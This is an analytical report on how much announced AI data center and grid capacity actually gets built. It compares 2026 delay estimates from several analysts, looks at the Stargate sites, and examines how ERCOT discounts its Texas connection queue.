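Accelerators need buildings with power and cooling, and developers announce far more of these buildings than they finish. In March 2025 a developer called Energy Abundance announced Data City, a 5-gigawatt (GW) campus near Laredo, Texas, with the first 300 megawatts (MW) due in 2026. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) lists it among the seven largest AI campuses proposed. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, found no news of the project since then and no physical progress in satellite images. The whole United States added 8.5 GW in 2025, according to Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026), so a total of announced capacity that includes Data City counts the equivalent of more than half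 of that year's national additions at a site with no visible construction.

### From announcement to installed chips

A data center goes through roughly six stages, though developers often work on several at once. The word "gigawatts" means something different at each.

| Stage | What happens | What a headline's gigawatts usually count |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | A developer publishes a plan | The whole campus, including phases many years away |
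| Land and power | The developer secures a site and a grid connection or generators | The most power the site might ever draw |
| Permits and financing | Officials approve the plans, and a customer and lenders sign | Capacity under contract |
| Construction | Crews clear land, put up buildings and install cooling | One building or the whole campus |
| Energized power | The site starts to draw electricity | Power for the whole facility, including cooling |
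| Installed chips | The customer connects its accelerators | Power for the computing equipment alone |

The last two rows differ by a known amount. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts a facility's power at about 1.3 times that of its computing equipment, so a 1 GW site can power about 770 MW of computing equipment. Sites also rarely draw their full capacity. Goldman Sachs assumes they draw 70 percent on average, so it forecasts 95 GW of US capacity at the end of 2027 but only 66 GW of demand.

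The differences are much larger at the early stages. The developer CloudBurst announced a 1.2 GW campus in San Marcos, Texas, with only 50 MW due in 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis found public estimates that put all 1.2 GW in 2026, 24 times what the company had promised for that year.

The same analysts take a project seriously once it has at least two of three things: land, a definite source of power, and permits. Equipment orders are another good sign because they require deposits. Buyers of on-site power systems now commonly pay 10 to 15 percent in advance to hold a place in the queue. Announcing a site costs almost nothing by comparison, so developers can announce several and build on whichever gets power first.

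Most of the time it takes to develop a data center passes before construction begins. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) puts the whole process at 5.3 years for Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon and 8.4 years for other developers. Preparation takes 3 of those years for the four companies and 5.7 for the others, while construction times differ less, at 2.3 and 2.7 years. Other firms use shorter construction times, with Goldman Sachs at 18 to 24 months after permits and the data firm Sightline Climate at 12 to 18 months. A forecaster's choice among these figures can easily move a project's expected completion from one calendar year to the next.

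A project that has money, a customer and a site can still fall behind schedule late in construction. In March 2025 the developer DataOne promised the cloud company Nebius 25 MW in New Jersey by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year. The shell went up very quickly, but suppliers delivered late and the cooling and electrical work took longer than planned. In mid-December about 25 MW had power, a quarter of what DataOne had promised for the end of the month. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the first 50 MW building was complete in January or February 2026, after 10 or 11 months, and call that very fast for the industry. A low completion rate can therefore result from an extreme promise as much as from slow construction.

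### How much arrives on time

The most widely quoted estimate for 2026 came from Sightline Climate, whose analyst Wang (2026) estimated in February, in *Data center outlook*, that 30 to 50 percent of the capacity due that year would not come online by the end of the year. Sightline Climate (2026) drew on a list of 777 data centers larger than 50 MW, announced worldwide since 2024, with a combined capacity of 190 GW. About 140 of them, with at least 16 GW of capacity, were due in 2026. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* reports that 5 GW was under construction and that up to 11 GW showed no sign of construction.

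By this estimate, 8 to 11 GW would open on time. Only 5 GW was under construction, so another 3 to 6 GW would have had to go from no visible work to full operation in ten months, less than the building time Sightline considers typical. Either the estimate was too high or crews were already working at sites where Sightline had seen no construction. According to Axios, Sightline wrote that the remaining capacity could open in 2026 only with a dramatic acceleration.

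Sightline's record for 2025 is firmer because that year is over. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* reports that 26 percent of the 110 projects due that year were late. Goldman Sachs has a similar figure for the United States, where about 72 percent of data centers scheduled to open within four quarters have historically opened on time. It expects the rate to fall to about 60 percent of capacity over the next year and 50 percent over the next two years. The bank uses schedules from the data firm Aterio, which checks company announcements against permits and satellite images.

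Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reported in July that the energy-intelligence firm Currence also arrived at 30 to 50 percent. Currence's other figures (777 projects, 190 GW, 16 GW due, 5 GW under construction) are identical to Sightline's from February, so they are not a second measurement and cannot show how much construction started between February and July.

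SynMax, which sells satellite analysis, estimated in April that about 40 percent of US data center projects due in 2026 would be more than three months late. The *Financial Times* first reported the estimate, and Tom's Hardware relayed it in *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. SynMax looks for milestones such as cleared land and foundations, then compares them with permits, company statements and interviews.

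SynMax's capacity forecasts are harder to follow. *Data Center Construction Trends*, published in April 2026, reports that nearly 600 US projects with more than 30 GW had once claimed a 2026 opening. SynMax thought about 200 of them, with 10 GW, were likely to open that year. In July, *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers. It Will Deliver 14–16* gave a forecast of 14 to 16 GW, about 50 percent higher, although SynMax described its forecast as unchanged since January. The completion rate also depends on the total used for comparison, since the July forecast is about half of the 30 GW originally claimed but 67 to 76 percent of the 21 GW that other analysts expected.

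SynMax also wrote in July that projects under construction were advancing on schedule and that delays came from the stages before construction. That is hard to reconcile with its April figure of 40 percent, unless "on schedule" refers to SynMax's own expected dates rather than the developers'. Construction executives quoted by the *Financial Times* complained of too few electricians and pipe fitters. In September, *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) likewise found that shortages of skilled labor and equipment were threatening projects backed by big technology companies.

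### How much ever gets built

Some estimates cover whether a data center will ever be built, regardless of when. Their percentages are usually lower, partly for a reason that has little to do with failure.

MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026) reports that 526 of the 583 projects announced in 2025, or 90 percent, had not reached construction by June 2026. GlobalData, the research company that made the count, rated only 31 of the 526 as highly likely to reach construction. But if preparation takes three to six years, even sound projects announced in 2025 should rarely have reached construction by June 2026.

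The problem gets worse when announcements are growing quickly. If the capacity announced doubles every year and every project breaks ground exactly three years after its announcement, seven eighths of everything ever announced is less than three years old. Only one eighth is under construction or finished at any given time, even though developers will build all of it. The real pipeline is nearly as young. Of the 306 GW in Uptime Institute's list of proposals since 2021, 59 percent dates from 2025.

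Older proposals provide a fairer test. Uptime Institute examined the 250 projects above 100 MW that developers announced from 2021 to 2024. By January 2026, 12 percent had early phases running and another 37 percent were progressing toward that point. Developers had canceled 3 percent, and the remaining 48 percent were stalled, delayed or uncertain.

Uptime Institute expects developers to build half of all proposed data centers, and half of those built to reach their planned power. It concludes that only 25 percent of the planned power will be used. This assumes that the data centers that fall short of their planned power use none at all. If they reached half their planned power on average, the total would be 37.5 percent.

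That is close to an October estimate that developers will build 35 percent of announced US capacity. EconoTimes' *An Estimate Puts U.S. Data-Center Buildout at 35% of Announced Capacity* does not name the estimate's source and says only that the method drew on thousands of planned facilities. Nobody can check the estimate without knowing who made it or which projects it covered, so its agreement with Uptime Institute adds little. CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026) reports, at third hand, a similar figure from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that 33 percent of 241 GW was under active development. That figure describes the current pipeline, while the October estimate predicts how much will eventually be built.

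| Published in 2026 | Source | Region | Measured against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Uptime Institute | World | Power of all proposals above 100 MW since 2021 | 25% eventually in use |
| February | Sightline Climate | World | 16 GW due in 2026 | 50–70% on time |
| April | Tom's Hardware, on SynMax | US | Projects due in 2026 | About 40% over three months late |
| May | Goldman Sachs | US | Capacity scheduled for the next year | About 60% on time |
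| June | MEED, on GlobalData | World | 583 projects announced in 2025 | 10% past the planning stage |
| July | SynMax | US | 21 GW that others forecast for 2026 | 14–16 GW |
| October | EconoTimes | US | All announced capacity | 35% eventually built |

### The quarrel over "half canceled"

In April Bloomberg published US figures from Sightline showing about 12 GW due in 2026, of which about 5 GW was under construction. Sightline had counted only nine cancellations, but other outlets soon ran headlines saying that half of all data centers were being delayed or canceled.

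Knuhtsen and colleagues disputed the figure in June, arguing mainly that Sightline's list is incomplete and contains too many speculative giant projects. By their satellite count, the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW of their own data centers under construction. Other firms' figures support them. Sightline counted nearly 6 GW of openings worldwide in 2025, but Goldman Sachs counted 8.5 GW in the United States and SynMax about 11 GW. Oddly, 5 GW also appears as the amount under construction both for the world and for the United States.

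SemiAnalysis also argued that most of the missing capacity had never been realistic for 2026, because its developers lacked permits, customers or equipment. It said a competent forecaster would have dated that capacity 2028 or later. This is a good reason not to use raw announcements as a forecast, but it doesn't refute Sightline's result, because Sightline was measuring how many of the developers' published dates would hold. SemiAnalysis removes the projects it finds implausible before forecasting the rest, so it can find few delays in the same year that Sightline finds many.

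The analysts' remaining evidence is weaker. The firm's forecast of what the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1 percent in six months, and its forecast for rented data centers by less than 5 percent. A steady forecast can still be wrong, as the 450 mm wafer dates were. The analysts also present their forecast of 1.7 GW for the cloud company CoreWeave at the end of 2026 as a success because it matches the company's own guidance, but in June that match showed only that the two forecasts agreed.

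The term "under construction" also causes confusion. Data Center Post gives a figure of 24 GW for the United States, when 40 GW was operating. Commercial Observer's *Texas Poised to Overtake Virginia as America's Data Center Development Capital* cites the property company JLL's figure of 35 GW at the end of 2025. By August 2026, JLL's count for North America was 66 GW, and customers had already committed to 95 percent of it, according to Vincent (2026), in *Reports*. Sightline's 5 GW included only capacity due that year, whereas JLL counts work that may finish much later.

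Most of the firms in this argument sell the data in dispute. SemiAnalysis put the end of its rebuttal behind a paywall, and SynMax ended its July article with a sales contact. Each has an interest in showing that its rivals count badly, but no obvious interest in a high or low total. Anyone who isn't a customer has to rely on summaries instead of the lists of sites, which makes the few independent checks more valuable.

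### Checking the 2026 forecasts

The 21 GW forecast for the United States comes from *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), also written for SemiAnalysis. SynMax objects that land for about 2 GW of it had not been cleared by July and that several more gigawatts would have to be built faster than usual.

Goldman Sachs seems to agree with SynMax. Its article describes 13.6 GW as "scheduled" for 2026, but that figure appears to account for delays already, since it nearly equals the 2.2 GW that opened in the first quarter plus the 11.5 GW Goldman Sachs expected in the other three after allowing for delays. If it allowed for 40 percent to be late, about 19 GW was scheduled for those three quarters before delays, or 21 GW for the full year. In that case, Goldman Sachs and SemiAnalysis started from about the same amount of construction and disagreed over how much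 of it would be late.

A gap of the same size could arise if one forecast counts total facility power and the other counts only the power used by computing equipment. A total of 21 GW of facility power supports about 16 GW of computing equipment, which is the top of SynMax's range. SynMax gives late projects as its reason, so units may not explain the gap, but anyone comparing the two forecasts should check that they measure the same thing.

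The first quarter's 2.2 GW is below the pace that every forecast requires. Goldman Sachs counted an average of 2.1 GW per quarter in 2025. To reach even 14 GW for the year, which would be a record, developers would have to open 3.9 GW in each remaining quarter. To reach 21 GW, they would need 6.3 GW per quarter, almost three times the first quarter's pace. Openings often bunch together when a large building gets power, so one slow quarter doesn't rule out either total.

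The database described in *AI data centers* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, offers a way to test individual sites. The group tracks large campuses through satellite images, permits and company documents. It records when construction began at each site, when the first building started operating and when the campus reached 1 GW. It estimates power from the size of the cooling equipment and normally allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation.

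By that rule, a building needed its roof by about August 3 to be operating at the end of 2026. As of June, CloudBurst had not started the shell of its first building, so its fourth-quarter date looked nearly impossible. One exception to the rule is Meta, which in 2025 put accelerators in weatherproof fabric tents before the permanent walls were ready. The power estimates are also rough. Where Epoch AI could compare them with other evidence, they differed by a factor of up to 1.5.

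Epoch AI's records can't be used to calculate a completion rate for the industry, because they include only sites for which there is strong evidence of existence. Data City would probably never have entered the database. The group also warns that some companies call a site operational when it first draws power and others when its computers start running.

Even figures for past years are uncertain. Yglesias (2026) writes in *There's an awful lot we don't know about data centers* that he gave up on an article in September because he could not find out how many data centers opened in 2025. Estimates of 8.5 and 11 GW for that year differ by almost 30 percent. If the counts for 2026 differ as much, Goldman Sachs and SynMax could both claim to have been right, though 21 GW would be easier to rule out.

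Forecasters have also underestimated how much gets built. Utility Dive reports that US data center capacity passed 47 GW at the end of 2025, 16 percent above BloombergNEF's forecast. The forecast was about 6.5 GW too low, which is most of a year's construction by Goldman Sachs' count. In July 2026 BloombergNEF raised its forecast for 2030 by 52 percent, to 118 GW.

### Fifty gigawatts in 2027

In October, SemiAnalysis forecast in *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) that the world would add more than 50 GW of data center capacity in 2027, roughly as much as it had built in total through 2024. The forecast was a response to the investor Brad Gerstner, who had called an earlier figure of 43 GW too aggressive. Gerstner thought about 25 GW was more likely, but called this a "hunch".

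SemiAnalysis's best evidence is a set of images of 40 campuses with more than 24 GW due in 2027. Most of that capacity is more than half finished, with cooling and electrical equipment already outside. If those campuses open on time, Gerstner's figure of 25 GW leaves almost no capacity for the several hundred other sites that the firm describes as well advanced. His figure is also well below the 36 GW that Goldman Sachs expects in the United States alone. SemiAnalysis has already removed the projects it considers unlikely, so reaching 25 GW by applying the usual 50 percent completion rate to its forecast would count the delays twice.

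Relying on the forecast's date still looks risky. The images cover less than half of the 50 GW, and the Nebius building's shell was up months before the building had full power. Many builders are also new to this kind of work. BloombergNEF found that companies that had never built a data center announced 52 of the 100 largest US projects. In the median project among those 100, the campus is 8.7 times as large as anything its developer has finished.

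A finished building may also have to wait for chips. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis think memory and processors could become the main constraint in 2027 or 2028. BloombergNEF expects energy to be the tighter limit over a longer period, with enough chips sold through 2033 to fill 63 GW more US capacity than energy supplies will allow. If SemiAnalysis is right, the industry could meet the 50 GW forecast but add much less computing than that capacity could support.

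### Stargate since January 2025

On January 21, 2025, President Donald Trump announced Stargate, a venture of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle that would invest up to $500 billion in AI infrastructure over four years. The Texas Tribune (2025) reports that Larry Ellison of Oracle said ten data centers were already under construction in Texas, with ten more on the way. Ellison probably meant individual buildings, since he said each was half a million square feet. The partners also set out to secure 10 GW, which meant signing agreements for that capacity without committing to have it running by a given date.

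The first site, in Abilene, Texas, was operating by January 2026, when winter weather damaged its liquid cooling and took it offline for a few days. Sightline Climate's *Powerstack 2* reports that OpenAI and Oracle then dropped a plan to expand it from 1.2 to 2 GW, after disputes over financing and repeated changes in OpenAI's forecasts of its needs. Their agreement for 4.5 GW at other sites stayed in place.

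The expansion went ahead without them. By May, according to Aterio's *Google and Blackstone TPU JV, Microsoft Expansion, and Amazon Land Deal*, Microsoft had secured the ninth and tenth buildings at Abilene, totaling about 672 MW, and crews were grading the land. OpenAI's plan for the site shrank, but the amount of computing due there hardly changed, so a list of canceled projects would have overstated the loss.

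| Site | Planned size | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Operating; OpenAI dropped the expansion and Microsoft took it |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 1.4 GW | Work visible on one of ten buildings in April |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | One building under construction in April |
| Michigan | 1.4 GW | First building under construction by midyear |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.45 GW on-site power plant | Fuel supply blocked; estimates of first power range from 2027 to 2029 |
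| United Kingdom and Norway | | Halted |

The Shackelford County campus was due in the second half of 2026. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of that year, but considered 2027 more realistic. In April, OpenAI and Oracle denied any delay. Their statements and the images may both be accurate, because a company can be on schedule for its first building while the whole campus is far behind the publicized date. MEED also reports that in December 2025 Oracle moved several of OpenAI's data centers from 2027 to 2028.

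The New Mexico site, publicly scheduled to start operating in the fourth quarter of 2026, had the most visible slip. The developers first planned two separate gas power plants, each with emissions just below 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for stricter rules. State regulators calculated that one of the plants could emit up to 521 tons. In April Oracle switched to fuel cells, which emit far less but still needed gas from a new pipeline that was supposed to open on August 15. In March the state had refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and in May the federal energy regulator began a full review.

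In June Oracle told investors it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues expected first power in 2029. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* also concludes from satellite images that the project will probably miss 2027. The permit files gave reason to doubt the date months before Oracle changed it, much as the power figures in the 2001 chip roadmap did for its clock speeds.

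Abilene is the only one of these sites operating so far, and its 1.2 GW is 12 percent of the original 10 GW. The four-year period runs until early 2029, so it is too early to treat that share as a completion rate. Three other sites are under construction, which makes total failure unlikely, but most of the remaining capacity would have to open in the last two years to meet the target.

### Spending plans that were too low

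The largest cloud companies spent more than they had told investors to expect, while developers delivered fewer gigawatts than they had promised. The table compares the cloud companies' first spending guidance for each year with what they actually spent. The figures come from the companies' earnings statements, and Amazon's first figure is its chief financial officer's quarterly rate multiplied by four.

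| Company and year | First guidance ($ billion) | Actual ($ billion) | Difference from the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2025 | 75 | 91 | +22% |
| Amazon, 2025 | About 105 | About 130 | +24% |
| Meta, 2025 | 60–65 | 72 | +16% |
| Meta, 2024 | 30–35 | 39 | +21% |
| Meta, 2023 | 34–39 | 28 | −23% |

The three companies together spent about 21 percent more than planned in 2025, and about a quarter of the data centers on Sightline's list were late that year. Both can happen because spending guidance covers a single year, for which a company has already ordered most of its equipment, while a campus announcement may cover a decade and depend on customers who haven't signed. Each company also reports its spending every quarter, so investors would soon notice inflated guidance.

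Spending, like chip revenue, is an imperfect measure of computing capacity because it rises with prices. It also includes chips, land and buildings that will not open for years, and Amazon's includes warehouses. JLL counted more than $700 billion in planned capital spending by the largest cloud companies, but nobody can convert that sum directly into gigawatts.

Meta's spending guidance for 2023 was too high because the company changed its plans. It lowered the range three times in the nine months after October 2022, which is less time than a data center usually takes to build. It cited a redesign of its data centers, savings on servers and late deliveries. Spending guidance has been a better forecast than campus announcements, but it is a poor one when a company later decides to build less.

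## Power plans and grid-connection requests

By June 2026, developers had asked to connect 474 GW of large new customers to the Texas grid, about 90 percent of it for data centers, according to the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT, 2026), which runs the grid for most of the state. That is more than five times the grid's record demand of 85.5 GW, set in August 2023 (Texas Tribune, 2026), and about 4.5 times the 105 GW of generating capacity that ERCOT's *Leveraging Load Flexibility for Grid Reliability* (2026) lists for the summer.

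Very few of these projects are drawing power. In April, ERCOT (2026) sorted an earlier total of 445.8 GW by the stage each request had reached.

| Stage in April 2026 | GW | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Met ERCOT's connection requirements | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to switch on, not yet operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Drawing power | 5.9 | 1.3% |

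### Why the queue is so long

A connection queue is a list of projects waiting for a grid operator to study them. For power plants, engineers work out what new lines and equipment each project would require, and the operator assigns the cost (Berkeley Lab, *Queued Up*, 2025). ERCOT studies new customers of 75 MW or more in a similar way.

A developer considering several sites for one campus has good reason to request a connection at each, because an early place in line is valuable and has usually cost little, and withdrawing costs little. Energy Central's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* calls the extra requests "phantom" loads. If a company applies at five sites and builds at one, four fifths of the capacity it requested will drop out of the queue even though its plans succeeded.

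The Texas queue also grew too fast for its size to be very informative. Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* puts it at 63 GW at the end of 2024 and 226 GW in November 2025. The queue then doubled in about seven months.

### How ERCOT discounts the requests

ERCOT's *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes* (Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel, 2025) reports on large customers due to start between 2022 and 2024. On average they started about 220 days late, and the data centers among them drew only 49.8 percent of the power they had requested.

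A second discount applies to load backed by "officer letters". A Texas utility can count a customer that has signed nothing if one of the utility's officers attests in writing that the load is coming. Of the officer-letter load due in 2024, 55.4 percent was in service by February 2025.

Haesler (2025), in *2025 RTP Load Update*, shows how ERCOT combined the two rates. A 100 MW data center backed only by an officer letter became

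100 MW × 0.554 × 0.498 = 27.6 MW

That version, which ERCOT used to plan transmission lines, included signed contracts in full. Utility Dive reports that total demand in 2030 would be 208 GW according to the utilities' combined figures and 138 GW according to ERCOT's adjusted forecast.

ERCOT was more skeptical when it forecast its own revenue. It charges a fee on electricity use, and for this forecast it assumed a full-year delay and counted only 20 percent of the energy from officer letters. If the discounts multiply as before, the same 100 MW data center counts as about 10 MW. Vegas and colleagues explain that ERCOT wanted a conservative funding base. The two forecasts can both be sensible, because building too few lines and overestimating income cause different problems, but neither is a neutral estimate of what will happen.

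The discounts could be too large or too small. A project due in December 2024 had only two months to be counted in the 55.4 percent, so some of the load that ERCOT's method treated as lost was probably just late. But Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues argue in *Predicting the Unpredictable* that rates from 2022 to 2024 are too high for projects due between 2027 and 2032, because more can still go wrong with them. Most of those later requests also lacked the identifying information needed to check them.

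The study, by the consultancy DNV and ERCOT staff, supports the 49.8 percent figure. In meter readings from 54 data centers, peak demand levelled off at 40 to 50 percent of the approved connection capacity after about two years. But only six of the 54 were large AI sites, and 13 were cryptocurrency mines. AI training can keep a site's chips busy for weeks, so AI campuses may use a larger share of their capacity.

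### Batch Zero

In April 2026 the standard method forecast 368 GW for 2032. ERCOT warned that this was "not a prediction of what will be built" and later acknowledged that few people in the industry found it credible for planning (ERCOT, 2026).

ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) offered the state's regulators two replacements. One would apply an updated success rate based on which computing projects had started by March 2026. The other would count projects that qualified for Batch Zero, a new process in which ERCOT studies many large customers together. The regulators chose the Batch Zero option in June and told ERCOT to use only the most mature group of projects, called base load.

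Forecasts of how much would qualify varied widely. ERCOT expected more than 100 GW in the study as a whole, while the energy-data firm Enverus expected 55 projects totaling 21.7 GW. One utility, AEP Texas, already had 41 GW under contract through 2030, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. Enverus may have judged much of that load unready, but its total seems low.

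On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott interrupted the process by ordering an audit of every data center seeking a connection, and ERCOT missed its August 7 deadline for sorting the projects. ERCOT's *Batch Zero Verification and Audit* (2026) also lists a pause on switching on new data centers. *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (Walton, 2026) reported that the pause could also affect the long-term forecast. State environmental permits were moving again by mid-November, according to *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* (Rains, 2026). Developers could not have foreseen this delay from their project files in July.

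### From a queue total to expected load

Data centers account for about 427 of the 474 GW in the Texas queue. A rough estimate of how much power they will actually use divides the 427 GW by the number of sites at which a typical developer has applied. The result is then multiplied by the share of real projects that developers complete and by the share of its connection capacity that a finished site uses.

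| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center requests (GW) | 427 | 427 | 427 |
| Applications per real project | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Real projects (GW) | 85 | 142 | 213 |
| Completion rate | 25% | 50% | 55% |
| Completed connections (GW) | 21 | 71 | 117 |
| Share of the connection used | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Expected load (GW) | 9 | 36 | 59 |

The last row is the sum of each site's peak, regardless of when it occurs. The number of applications per project is a guess, because developers rarely disclose their other sites. This number affects the estimates as much as the completion rate does. Even so, all three estimates are far below 427 GW.

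The completion rate has to come from a list without duplicates. ERCOT's 55.4 percent and similar rates describe requests as utilities filed them, so any duplicates already lower the rate. Dividing by three and then applying such a rate would remove the same duplicates twice.

Rosenberg and colleagues mostly avoided the problem by starting from projects developers had publicly announced and checking a sample against permits, satellite images and interviews. They forecast 42 GW of data centers installed in ERCOT's region in 2030 and 48 GW in 2035, but they expect data centers to draw only 14 GW in 2035 when demand on the whole grid peaks. Gigawatt figures for data centers can therefore differ by a factor of three or more within one forecast, depending on whether they measure installed capacity or demand at the grid's peak.

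### How many queued power plants get built

Queues for power plants go back much further than those for data centers. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory track them in an annual report, *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025). Of the capacity requested from 2000 to 2019, 13 percent was operating by the end of 2024, developers had withdrawn 77 percent, and the rest was still waiting. The median time from request to operation was under two years for plants finished between 2000 and 2007, but had since grown to more than four.

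The newest edition, with data through 2025, shows that developers withdrew more than 750 GW that year, a record, according to the American Public Power Association. The association reports that the laboratory thinks new connection rules and market conditions may both have contributed. The federal rules require larger deposits and penalize late withdrawals. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) counts another 245 GW withdrawn and 224 GW added in the first half of 2026, which left 1,919 GW in the queues. Many of the withdrawn projects would never have been built, and their departure shortens the wait for others, so withdrawals on this scale need not mean that construction is collapsing.

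Applying the 13 percent completion rate to the Texas data centers would give 55 GW, but there is little reason to expect data centers to be completed at the same rate as power plants. A solar developer may drop a project when the grid operator assigns it an expensive line upgrade, because the plant has to sell electricity at the market price and can't charge more to cover the upgrade. Electricity is a small part of an AI data center's cost, so its owner can afford the same upgrade. The 13 percent also comes from requests that had at least five years to succeed or fail, while most of the Texas requests are less than two years old.

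A withdrawn data center may also reappear in another state. ERCOT needs to know whether the load will arrive in Texas, but the state hardly matters for the growth of AI computing. So a company could get all the power it wanted even if every queue had a low completion rate.

### Forecasts compared with actual demand

In April 2025, Texas utilities' figures implied that demand would peak at 94 GW that year. Demand stayed below the 2023 record of 85.5 GW, so the forecast, made only months ahead, was at least about 10 percent too high. Weather may explain part of the gap. For 2026, Sierra Club's *Texas Transmission Series Part 1* (2026) reports a forecast of up to 112 GW, which ERCOT cut to between 90 and 98 GW. The highest hourly demand in June was 82.8 GW (ERCOT, 2026), but Texas demand usually peaks in August.

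Despite the misses in earlier years, the forecast for 2029 rose from 197 GW in the utilities' 2025 figures to 278 GW in the 2026 edition. The chip roadmaps moved dates back when a technology ran late, but these forecasts keep rising for later years even as the near years come in low, because each edition adds more requests than it removes.

Individual data-center projects in Texas are also late. SynMax's *ERCOT 2026 Vulcan Summer Analysis* (2026) found 4.7 GW of data-center load due by August 2026, about half of it for cryptocurrency, and judged 3.1 GW of the total unlikely to be ready by then.

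In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills argued in *Forbes* that the internet already used about 8 percent of US electricity and that computing could use half within a decade. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Berkeley Lab found that the 8 percent figure was roughly eight times too high. In 2010 data centers used about 2 percent of US electricity, and total US electricity consumption had grown by less than 1 percent a year since 2000. Measurements in Silicon Valley showed that the error arose partly because planners had used the power data centers were designed for, which included generous safety margins, instead of the power they drew.

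Power companies built for growth anyway. Vegas and colleagues note that more than 27 GW of gas plants joined the Texas grid over five years in the early 2000s. Nationally, the building boom left so much spare capacity that several plant owners went bankrupt.

The comparison is limited because data-center capacity is growing, even if the forecasts exaggerate the growth. By Rosenberg and colleagues' count, total capacity in ERCOT's region rose from 5.8 to 9.0 GW in the year to July 2025.

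### Are there enough chips?

Analysts can also check a forecast of data-center load against the supply of chips. In 2025 the consultancy London Economics, working for an environmental law group, calculated that the data centers in US forecasts would need about 90 percent of the world's new AI chips through 2030, although the United States was buying less than half. Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report* (2025) compared utility forecasts with market analysts' reports and concluded that the utilities had probably overstated data-center load by roughly 25 GW.

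Both results depend on chip forecasts that TSMC has since overtaken. BloombergNEF's 2026 outlook reaches the opposite conclusion, forecasting that energy will limit US data centers more than chips will.

The Texas forecast fails the test even with generous assumptions. Large customers account for more than 250 GW of the 368 GW forecast for 2032. If data centers make up 90 percent of that, as they do in the queue, their share is about 225 GW. SemiAnalysis, one of the more optimistic forecasters, expects the world to add about 50 GW in 2027. At that pace, Texas would need three quarters of the capacity added worldwide from 2027 through 2032. Even if the world averaged 100 GW a year, it would need more than a third.

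### Turbines, fuel cells and reactors

Companies that can't wait for a grid connection are buying their own generation. Enverus counts 23 Texas projects, totaling about 12 GW, that have bypassed the queue this way, so a queue can also leave out real demand.

The table compares the dates companies first gave with the outcomes or latest dates as of the end of 2025. The information comes from company announcements and news reports. The planned NuScale plant had no AI customer, but it was the leading American small-reactor project.

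| Project | First date | Outcome or latest date |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, Memphis, with gas turbines on site | Fall 2025 | Running by September 2024 |
| Bloom Energy fuel cells for an Oracle data center | Within 90 days | 55 days |
| Three Mile Island restart, for Microsoft | 2028 | 2027 |
| Kairos reactor, for Google | 2030 | 2030 |
| Oklo reactor, Idaho | 2026 or 2027 | Late 2027 or early 2028 |
| TerraPower reactor, Wyoming | 2028 | 2030 |
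| NuScale reactors, Idaho | Mid-2020s | Canceled in 2023 |

Projects met their planned dates most reliably when they used equipment already in production. xAI brought in turbines on trailers, and Bloom was selling standard fuel cells. But quick delivery of a generator does not guarantee power. Oracle's fuel cells in New Mexico, for example, can't run until gas reaches them.

Large gas turbines are harder to get. GE Vernova, one of three main suppliers, ended 2025 with orders and reservations for about 80 GW and planned to make about 20 GW a year, so it already had about four years of production booked. A large gas plant announced for 2027 without a reserved turbine probably couldn't open that year. Energy Central reports that developers had withdrawn about 35 percent of the projects proposed for a Texas fund that subsidizes new gas plants, partly because they couldn't get turbines.

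The remaining gas capacity is more believable. ERCOT (2026) expects about 8.8 GW of new gas plants by the end of 2029, or roughly 2.3 GW a year. Vegas (2026) reports in *CEO Update* that 1.5 GW of gas and diesel generation joined the grid in the seven months to May 2026, a slightly faster rate. Batteries and solar made up most of the 10.8 GW added in those months.

Small reactors will matter little to AI power before 2030, even if every date holds. Oklo's first plant is planned to produce about 75 MW and Kairos's first plant for Google 50 MW, while a large campus needs a gigawatt or more. NuScale's project was cancelled after eight years of planning, when the projected price of its electricity had risen by more than half. The Three Mile Island restart date moved earlier, but that reactor ran until 2019, and its owner is repairing an existing plant with a proven design.

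### Which documents to trust

A power plan is more believable when someone would lose money by abandoning it. *Recent Developments in Texas Data Center Interconnections* (Soos, 2026) reports that most customers had to post security of $50,000 per megawatt to enter Batch Zero. For a 1 GW campus that is $50 million, enough to deter a speculator who holds only an option on some land. But a finished campus with its chips costs roughly $50 billion, so a large AI company could post security at several sites for a fraction of a percent of its budget.

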